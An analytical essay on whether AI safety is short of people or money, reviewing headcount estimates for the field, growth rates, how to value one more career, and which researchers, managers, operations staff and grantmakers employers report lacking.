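# Talent constraints in AI safety: how many researchers the field needs and what one more career is worth

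## What a talent constraint is, and what an estimate of a career must measure

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as testing what a model can do or studying how to keep it under its operators' control, and non-technical work, such as policy, grantmaking and running training programmes. For about a decade, people in the field have disagreed over whether it lacks people or money. The answer affects what donors fund and whether an engineer or civil servant should change career.

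Employers report posts that they cannot fill, while the programmes that prepare people for such posts reject most applicants. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, gives an example from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One round of its three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have written about hiring, reports that many research fellowships (programmes lasting some months in which newcomers do supervised work) accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That figure comes from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished when the review was written.

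Most of what outsiders can learn about this labour market comes from a few organisations. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board. MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers and reports having more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors per cohort. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker and the largest funder of AI safety. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and also employ safety researchers. Much of the literature comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. Several of these organisations have a stake in how many researchers the field is thought to need. MATS called AI risk the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained problem" in an advertisement for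 its own staff, and Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS.

### Why employers can lack staff and still reject most applicants

Both reports can be true because the people who apply are often not the people employers need. MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others, which pushes organisations to hire only people who need little supervision. A laboratory with five vacancies for project leaders and 500 applicants fresh from university may therefore fill none of the posts. At IAPS the mismatch was in skills, as many people wanted to do policy work and few wanted to run a programme.

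*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, operations and technology, who found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers seem to want experience combined with knowledge of the field and commitment to its aims, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotally that candidates for senior operations posts usually have either the experience or the knowledge and commitment, not both. The same review also allows for hiring errors. Even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and staff who face thousands of applications can spend little time on each, so some of the people turned away were probably suitable.

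Rejection rates are poor evidence of a surplus. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (80,000 Hours, 2018) put the usual acceptance rate for a job at 1–10%, so an employer that tripled its rate would still reject most applicants. Rejection rates also overstate how hard it is to find a job when people apply for several. If 100 people all apply for the same 20 jobs, each at a different employer, every employer accepts 1% of its applicants, but one person in five gets a job.

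### How the term arose and what it means

Effective altruism began with the question of how to spend money well, and its most distinctive career path was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Benjamin Todd argued against this emphasis in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). One of his examples was AI safety, where Elon Musk had given $10 million for research and other wealthy donors were willing to pay, but few people had the skills, which took years to acquire. Some readers understood him to mean that a capable person would easily find work. *The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase and described recent graduates who could not find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned with it. In a 2018 article, 80,000 Hours had already accepted part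 of the blame and proposed that people name the specific skill in short supply. It pointed out that the scarcer and more specific a skill is, the less likely any given reader is to have it. In April 2019 it added a warning to Todd's 2015 post.

Todd's definition remains useful when applied to a particular kind of worker. A field has a talent constraint of type X if one more paid worker with talent X would produce much more progress than additional funding equal to that worker's salary. Call the progress from the paid worker *W* and the progress from the salary money alone *M*. A funding constraint exists when *M* is itself large, because the field has good uses for money and not enough of it. Suppose that *W* is 10 units of progress. If suitable candidates are waiting at the going salary, an employer who receives the money can hire one, so *M* is also close to 10 and the field is short of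 money. If there are no such candidates and the employer can only buy more computing time, *M* might be 2, and the remaining 8 units depend on finding the person.

80,000 Hours has also used a second definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when people who could take an important job there would contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. It conceded that the result depends on what candidates could earn elsewhere. For example, two organisations might each value a hire at $300,000 a year. One wants a chief operating officer who could otherwise donate $250,000, and the other wants a community organiser who could otherwise donate $20,000. The advantage of direct work is $50,000 for the chief operating officer and $280,000 for the community organiser, although neither post is harder to fill than the other.

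An organisation can face both funding and talent constraints if it has an operating model it could expand but needs many expensive specialists to do so. It can also face neither, as several organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018. Something else probably held them back, such as limited management capacity or uncertainty about what to do next.

### What money can buy

One objection to the idea of a talent constraint is that employers who cannot find people may simply be paying too little. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* attributes this objection to Vipul Naik, who also saw considerations on the other side. One is that raising pay to attract a new hire can mean raising it for everyone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten staff, each paid $100,000, that must offer 10% more to attract an eleventh and, for fairness, give everyone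 the same rise. The new salary costs $110,000 and the other ten rises cost $100,000, so one hire costs $210,000. Higher pay also has little effect on people who care mainly about other things, and it may attract people who do not share the organisation's aims. Todd thought this last problem was severe in AI safety, because an employer can hardly tell from day to day whether the research is going well.

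These reasons explain why turning money into people is slow and increasingly expensive, but they only partly answer the objection, because money can also pay for fellowships and for managers who free researchers to supervise. A field with a talent constraint this year may therefore have had a funding constraint five years earlier, when nobody paid to train the people it now needs. More funding can also create a talent constraint. 80,000 Hours traces the hiring bottleneck to about 2014, when large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, began to increase demand for certain staff faster than people could learn the skills.

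Funding has since grown a great deal. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026, compared with $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in total that year, but that sum also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes.

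It is less clear how long the money will last, because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of giving depended on stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published after Anthropic had listed its shares, Chen (2026) suspected that some major donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asked how likely AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue. A loss that large could leave the field short of money instead of people in less time than it takes to train a researcher.

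### The four links of an estimate

Even if a shortage were proven, we would still need to estimate how much one particular person adds. This is the person's marginal value, the contribution of one more person, as opposed to the average over everyone already there. If ten researchers produce 20 useful results a year and an eleventh raises the total to 20.5, the average is close to two but the marginal value is half a result. One reason the two can differ is limited absorption capacity, the number of new people a field can employ in a year without lowering the quality of its work. If 40 supervisors can each take on two newcomers, the capacity is 80, whether 500 people apply or 5,000.

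Estimating what a person, hire or programme adds requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them. If a fellow would have entered the field a year later without the fellowship, the fellowship added one year of work, not a whole career. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work equally well. If the runner-up for a post would have achieved 80% as much, the person appointed adds only the remaining 20% in that post.

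Estimates of the value of a career in AI safety use some or all of the following product:

value of a career = years worked × productivity × counterfactual share × effect of extra research on risk

Productivity here is output per year relative to an average researcher, and the counterfactual share is the fraction of a person's output that would not have existed without that person. In a hypothetical example, someone who works for 8 years at 1.5 times the average, with a counterfactual share of 0.4, adds the equivalent of 8 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 4.8 years of an average researcher's work. If each extra year of such work lowers the probability of a catastrophe by one in ten million, the career lowers it by 4.8 in ten million. For someone who manages or recruits researchers, productivity has to measure the research that others do as a result.

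Employment records can help estimate how many years people work in the field if someone follows the same people over time. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* questions whether this figure applies to less prestigious programmes. The figure also gives little indication of how long alumni stay. If a tenth of those still in the field leave each year, the average stay is ten years; if a fifth leave, it is five. For someone who has not yet found a post, the expected number of years must also account for the chance of never finding one.

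Publications, supervisors' assessments and the monetary value that employers put on their hires are all evidence of how productive people are. 80,000 Hours believes that productivity is heavy-tailed, with the best people far more productive than their peers. If so, the average describes almost nobody. For example, if nine people produce one unit each and a tenth produces 11, the average is two. The best evidence about an individual also tends to become available late and remain private. The hiring managers whom MATS Research interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's, more than credentials or publications.

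The counterfactual share is harder to observe, so estimates often assume it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That result is proportional to the assumed 10%. The calculation also leaves out replaceability. If other candidates would have done 70% as much in the same jobs, the 100 careers become 30.

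Surveys provide some evidence of whether recruitment and training projects bring in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. However, a person who would have joined anyway could truthfully give that answer. Comparing applicants whom a programme narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected would better measure its effect on whether people join.

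Nobody can observe the effect of extra research on risk in time, so estimates have to draw on expert judgement, models of how research reduces danger, and partial signs such as whether AI companies adopt a technique. Even whether the research lowers or raises risk is in dispute. 80,000 Hours acknowledges critics who think the field has done more harm than good, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding its development. If they were right about a given line of work, a more productive researcher in that area would do more harm.

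Multiplying the terms compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way, and typically by a factor of about nine when they are independent. The terms may also be correlated, since an exceptional researcher is probably harder to replace. Suppose half of a group have a productivity of 2 and a counterfactual share of 0.6, and the other half have a productivity of 0.5 and a counterfactual share of 0.1. The average productivity is 1.25 and the average share is 0.35, which gives a product of about 0.44, but the average of the individual products is 0.625. Multiplying the averages would understate the group's contribution by 30% and overstate that of its weaker half almost ninefold.

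## How many people work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to a full-time job. The estimate is one person's count, made mostly from public web pages.

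### Counting organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese first made such a count in 2022. He listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many people at each worked full time on AI safety. His estimates added up to 277 technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones, which he rounded to 300 and 100. His lower and upper bounds for each organisation add up to a range of 140 to 761 people. Adding the bounds exaggerates the uncertainty if some guesses are too high and others too low, but not if the same mistake about who should count affects them all.

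For the new count, in September 2025, he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and called the number "an intuitive guess". The entries range from one FTE for a researcher working alone to 50 technical FTEs for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He gave no bounds this time.

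The first version of the 2025 count had 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations, but it listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the corrected version has 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations, plus 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The mistake changed the technical total by less than 3%, which is small compared with the other doubts about the count.

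### How fast the field has grown

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to his counts of technical FTEs and obtained growth of 21% a year. His 2022 model had given 28% a year and implied 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth fewer than the 604 he later counted. The model fell short partly because its curve ran below his own 2022 count of 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have produced about 580 by 2025.

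The growth rates are less reliable than the close match suggests, because McAleese did not have a headcount for every past year. In 2025 he assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff, so his data shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year it was founded. This overstates the size of the field in the early years and understates its growth since then. Someone who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people that year, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

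His tables support several growth rates for the three years from 2022. If we keep the assumption of constant staff, the organisations that existed in 2022 had 386 technical FTEs that year, and growth to 604 is 16% a year. If we start from the 277 people he actually counted in 2022, it is 30% a year. However, 80 of those 277 were independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes, and the 2025 table has no such category. Without them, growth from 197 to 604 is 45% a year. Organisations that he overlooked in 2022 and found later inflate the two higher rates. One example is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs in the new table. The true rate probably lies between 16% and 45%. The difference matters to anyone planning a training programme, because a field of 604 people would add about 97 in the following year at the lower rate and about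 272 at the higher rate.

Growth in non-technical work is even harder to measure. McAleese found that a straight line fitted these data well, but he also gave a growth rate of about 30% a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate falls over time and 30% can only be an average over some period. Part of the increase from 86 non-technical researchers in 2022 to 500 FTEs in 2025 comes from broader counting, since the later table includes advocacy groups such as PauseAI and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator.

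### Who is missing and who should not be there

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic objection. McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety, so his tables left out academics in ordinary computer science departments who study the subject without using the label. The researcher also put CHAI's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, against 10 in the table, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call their work AI safety. McAleese accepted that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and had suspected for some time that this gave too low a figure. Commenting on a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum question about what had become of the old figure of 400, he guessed that academic work on AI safety had grown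 faster than the new organisations.

Other entries are probably too high. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a researcher there pointed out that the centre also covers ethics and the humanities, and suggested that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. That would be about six FTEs; McAleese's own figure in 2022 was four. The technical table also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train, host or support researchers. A count of people doing research would exclude many of them.

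McAleese's revisions are weak evidence of how many researchers his current count misses. His 2022 data implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 data implied more than 100. A commenter on the 2025 analysis reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were there all along, today's total is probably too low by 50–100%. But the 2016 figure rose almost entirely because McAleese applied current staff numbers to past years. The 2025 table assigns 108 FTEs to organisations and individuals active by 2016, and 104 of these belong to organisations that were already in the 2022 count.

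Even so, the technical total is more likely to be too low than too high, because its overcounts are limited to particular, correctable entries, while it undercounts most of academia and much of China. The non-technical total could be wrong in either direction, because it depends on how much of a broad policy institute's work one counts as AI safety.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

Benjamin Hilton tried to limit this kind of ambiguity by stating rules for inclusion in his 2023 estimate for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He counted only time spent directly on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He excluded people still training for such work, and engineers building AI systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve another purpose. He estimated about 400 FTEs,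 with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

One of his starting points was AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation, he looked at the number of staff and researchers in the database and judged how many FTEs were working directly on existential risk. This gave means of 196 technical and 151 governance FTEs. He then adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic research, and got 580 technical and 100 governance FTEs. He also took McAleese's 2022 figures, changed the categories slightly, and got 267 and 81.

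Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

Together these make about 420, which Hilton reported as around 400. McAleese had also reached 400 in 2022, but this does little to confirm Hilton's figure because Hilton used that count as one of his three inputs. The input that explicitly allowed for academia had more than twice as many technical FTEs as either of the others, which fits the complaint that lists of organisations miss academics.

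The estimate for complementary roles, such as support staff, is far less certain. Hilton calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, then used the average ratio to estimate the total number of support staff. The mean was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. That interval runs from practically no support staff to almost six per researcher, so the whole field could have had anywhere from 400 to 2,700 people.

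Hilton spent about two days on the estimate. An earlier version, which took three or four hours, had produced 300, and he warned that the increase to 400 reflected a better estimate and not a notable change in the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives both the 300 from 2022 and McAleese's 1,100 from 2025, which makes the field appear to have grown 3.7 times. The increase is 2.75 times if Hilton's 400 is the starting point, and part of that comes from McAleese's broader definition.

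### Newer figures for companies and governments

No one appears to have published a full count of the field since September 2025, but newer figures exist for some large employers. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a count of safety staff at four AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the version of the column published in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

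McAleese's tables list only 105 FTEs at the same companies: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and none at xAI. The six months between the counts can explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and people rewarded for reporting flaws through bug bounties.

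OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across its main teams, so a search for safety roles would miss many of the people who do it. This is plausible, and one of McAleese's readers had also wondered why his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. But the claim is also convenient for a company with a reputation for safety, and outsiders cannot check it. xAI did not reply. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

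Counts of staff at government institutes also differ. The UK's AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), based on a visit in May, gives roughly 100 employees in all. The newspaper may have repeated a figure for technical staff only, or rounded heavily. Either way, McAleese's figure of 75 FTEs, 50 technical and 25 non-technical, now looks too low. The New York Times describes the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as smaller, and McAleese put it at 10.

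### What the definition does to the total

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The fourth row below replaces McAleese's 105 FTEs at the AI companies with Glass.ai's 373 people and leaves the rest of his count unchanged.

| Who counts | Approximate total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People working directly on existential risk from AI, 2022 | 400 | Hilton |
| The same people and their support staff | 1,200 | Hilton |
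| Staff at organisations associated with AI safety, 2025 | 1,100 | McAleese |
| The same, with a wider definition at AI companies | 1,370 | McAleese and Mint |
| Anyone working on major AI risks | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours |

80,000 Hours estimated that "a few thousand" people work on AI safety because it thought McAleese had missed organisations that do not describe their work as AI safety. It did not publish a calculation, and it noted that some of these people work on dangers other than power-seeking AI.

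The total we choose affects the estimated value of one more researcher, because returns to research probably diminish as a field grows. If every doubling of the field brings the same benefit, one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there. Joining a field of 400 is then worth 2.75 times as much as joining one of 1,100, and 7.5 times as much as joining one of 3,000. We also need to define the field the same way throughout the calculation. If 3,000 people brought about a reduction in risk and we divide it by 1,100, we overstate the average contribution almost threefold.

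For an individual, the size of a specialism may matter more than the size of the field. In McAleese's table, organisations classed under interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, have 122 FTEs, while those classed under AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it has harmful aims, have 11. These figures are rough because he put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability, and control research at larger organisations is missing from the control figure. But if the difference is anywhere near that large, the average for the whole field is a poor guide to the value of joining either specialism.

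These totals don't show how many people the field needs. A reader of Hilton's estimate asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later answered that a few thousand FTEs seemed like a minimum, judging by projects such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. He took the figures from ChatGPT, and he also listed the Apollo programme, with 400,000 FTEs, and Newton's law of gravitation, with one, so the answer depends heavily on which projects are considered similar. Most of his examples also succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to how often an effort of that size fails. Even if we accept his minimum, whether the field has reached it depends on who counts as working on AI safety. By McAleese's count the field would have to double or triple, but by 80,000 Hours' broader estimate it may already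 be large enough.

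## Which people employers say they lack

The most detailed evidence on which people are scarce comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 interviews, each 30 to 120 minutes long, held in the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. John Teichman held the second round, of 23 interviews, in late 2025. His interviewees, mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers, worked at AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

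Neither study produced answers that can be counted. The first promised its interviewees anonymity and published a "distilled consensus" without saying how many people held each view. MATS describes the second as a synthesis of impressions, and chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. Both deal mainly with technical research. The first left governance organisations out of its results because it had too little data on them, and the second included only a few.

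MATS began the first study to check a claim it often heard, that AI safety lacked research leaders above all. It found this was true mainly of medium-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research insight.

### The three types of researcher

The 2024 study sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think of new lines of research and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects, or communicating. MATS counted most of its own staff as amplifiers. The types are rough, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

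Iterators, amplifiers and connectors also differ in how easily an employer can find or train them. An iterator usually has a record of papers or code from another field, but may need six months or more of training. Amplifiers mostly learn their skills in ordinary jobs. Connectors take much longer to train, because they develop their ideas by arguing with people who already work on AI safety. The most widely accepted way to recognise a good connector was for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks.

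The study ranked what each kind of employer wanted:

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 FTEs) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 FTEs) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had long lists of experiments they wanted to run. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's ideas and had little use for a second person with ideas of their own. At around 20 staff, they began to need people who could manage projects and researchers. The evidence for the last row is less direct, because yams and colleagues inferred that funders would prefer iterators from funders' comments that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on established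 topics.

Employers almost everywhere had little demand for connectors, although many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. MATS decided to favour iterators in its admissions. But a reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector with a new agenda may be most useful as the founder of a new organisation, and interviews with existing employers would miss that need. The study's lead author replied that the team had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations.

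Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, disputed the first row. That team considered managers its most important hire and also depended on research engineers to build the tools for large experiments. The lead author answered that one manager lets an employer hire five to ten more iterators, so employers need far fewer managers than iterators. The lead author also credited the manager with about half the team's output, which makes one manager worth 2.5 to 5 iterators if the employer could not otherwise have hired the team.

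This reply affects how to read the table, because the role employers want the most people for may not be the one where an extra hire adds the most value. Suppose a company wants eight iterators and one manager to supervise them. Hiring the manager might add as much as hiring four iterators. The study does not specify whether its interviewees had the number of people wanted or their marginal value in mind. MATS needed to know the number wanted to decide whom to admit, but someone choosing between the two careers needs to know the marginal value.

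### What employers said in late 2025

The second study's main finding was a shortage of supervisors, which left organisations unable to take on more staff even when they had the money. Some large organisations were exceptions. They had enough supervisors to grow, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring, and more applicants would not remove those limits.

Employers with little time to supervise also have to avoid hiring the wrong person, so they relied heavily on first-hand experience of a candidate. Ordinary academic references helped little because, according to one comment in the study, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A known AI safety researcher who has supervised many newcomers can compare a candidate with the others. Employers therefore find it hard to tell a capable candidate from a weak one when no such researcher has seen them work, and part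 of the shortage may be a lack of proof that candidates are good.

Interviewees disagreed about how to get better evidence about candidates. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. The shorter trial would probably show whether someone fits into a team, but four weeks gives them little time to show they can choose and complete a project alone. Employers also asked for standard written evaluations from fellowship mentors, which would cost far less than either kind of trial.

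Employers found that the hardest skill to teach was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, set a project's scope and decide what to do first without constant guidance. Frontier AI companies also needed experienced software engineers to build safety measures into products without making them worse at other tasks. They mostly filled those posts with engineers they already employed, so a fellowship graduate had little chance of getting one.

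Iterators were still most in demand for technical research. But most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. They also reported growing demand for amplifiers, especially in governance.

It is unclear how much weight to give this forecast. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly assessed it. His impression was that the three types were still useful but that employers' emphasis was shifting. The two studies used different samples and published no counts, so we cannot tell whether supervisors became scarcer between 2024 and 2025 or whether Teichman happened to speak to more people who lacked them.

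The lack of a check matters most for connectors because they take a long time to train. A programme that waits for vacancies will probably be too late to fill them, but one that starts now could leave its graduates without jobs if the forecast is wrong, as the reader who asked about the 2024 report feared.

### Other scarce groups

In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek collected everything she could find from the previous three years or so about hiring in AI safety. Her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, includes roles that the MATS studies barely covered and distinguishes claims based on published data from those based on conversations. She had been in the field for only four months, but several more experienced people commented on the draft.

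The best-supported claim is that employers lack senior researchers and research managers, which both BlueDot Impact's work and the MATS interviews support. A research manager keeps other people's projects on course and does not have to be an outstanding researcher. Employers disagree about how much research background the job requires. In interviews with AI safety organisations in 2026, one person argued that a good project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought that a senior manager could learn enough in weeks.

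Some published evidence also suggests a shortage of security specialists, who protect AI companies' models and systems from theft and attack. Respondents to a 2023 survey often named them as scarce. A more recent analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board found that nearly half the posts at AI companies required information security skills. This is the closest figure in the review to a vacancy statistic, but it measures demand, not how many posts stay empty, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. Zurek was unsure how long the demand would last now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities themselves.

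In policy, the main gap MATS found was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how officials made policy. People learn much of this only by working in government. Some posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, and the work is often in Washington or Brussels, which shrinks the pool further. Zurek's most comprehensive public source on governance hiring dated from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggested a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge and for experienced political operators. She was less certain about policy than about any other part of her review.

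Most of the evidence on senior operations staff is private, including five unpublished interviews that Zurek held with people in such jobs. Finance and legal staff can come from outside the field, but organisations usually want a head of operations or chief of staff who knows it. An empty post at that level can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else, because nobody is there to run recruitment, contracts and payroll. However, the head of one small research organisation told interviewers in 2026 that it had solved this problem by hiring someone through a recommendation.

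The review's evidence on leaders and founders is almost entirely anecdotal. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that struggled to find a leader, and noted that such a shortage would be hard to see from outside because a researcher may take the job out of duty. She found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Coefficient Giving evidently believes founders are scarce, since *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters to find them.

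### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects a funder supports, and increasingly also look for people to start new ones. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders and advisers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that several major funders say a lack of staff limits their giving, and concludes that the field will need dozens more grantmakers.

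Coefficient Giving made the strongest case for a shortage in a recruitment post, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Muehlhauser argued that when a good candidate turns down an offer, the organization usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one, so the grants are delayed another year. But the same hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications, and some rejected applicants concluded that there was no shortage.

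The blogger Scott Alexander, who has occasionally worked as a temporary grantmaker, questioned whether the shortage was real. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

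Muehlhauser answered that an organisation Coefficient Giving thinks well of may still have a funding gap, for example because it wants a wider range of donors or because its next project is less valuable than other uses of the money. He also expected most of the new staff time to go into working out what the field lacks and finding people to build it, which takes far longer than judging applications. His team had often hired people straight from university, but it could take on only a limited number before it needed more managers.

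One reader raised a different objection by extrapolating McAleese's count to about 1,400 FTEs and dividing by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people each. At ten staff per organisation, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and fewer without the people at companies and government institutes who need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the count was too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, since much of the work is drawing in people who are not yet in the field. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for more grantmakers depend on how well funders can create new organisations. Funders have pointed to successes but have not published a success rate.

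Several readers asked why Coefficient Giving did not lower its hiring standards. Muehlhauser replied that there were several reasons but gave only one, that managers' time is also scarce. Whether that reason is sufficient depends on how much supervision a weaker hire needs. Suppose a candidate just below the bar would direct $30 million a year to grants that are 80% as good as usual, which is equivalent to $24 million of the usual grants. The hire is worthwhile if supervision takes a tenth of the time of a manager who directs $100 million a year, which costs $10 million in grantmaking, but not if it takes a quarter, which costs $25 million. Coefficient Giving has published no figures that would let outsiders judge which case is more realistic.

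### Whether generalists are the largest gap

Some people who run training programmes think the field has put too much effort into finding researchers. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates argued that the most serious shortage is of generalists, the people who run programmes, organisations and recruitment. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior figures. By their account, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom often no more than five meet the basic requirements.

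They traced the difference to how people enter the field. Fellowships train far more researchers than generalists. Aspiring generalists have no clear career ladder or equivalent way to prove themselves, and depend on referrals and personal networks to find jobs. They also thought that the field had more good ideas than people to carry them out, so an additional researcher outside the top tenth now adds less than before. They claimed only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they generally do more good.

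One weakness of the comparison is that most of the non-research vacancies considered required considerable knowledge of AI safety, beyond an introductory course. That requirement rules out most experienced managers, so the result depends on whether the jobs really need it. Topaz and colleagues argued that they do, because someone who runs a programme has to recognise opportunities that an outsider would miss. The first MATS study gives some reason to doubt this. It found amplifiers in good supply outside the field and reported that organisations often hired them successfully with little prior exposure to AI safety, although too few were entering the field to meet demand.

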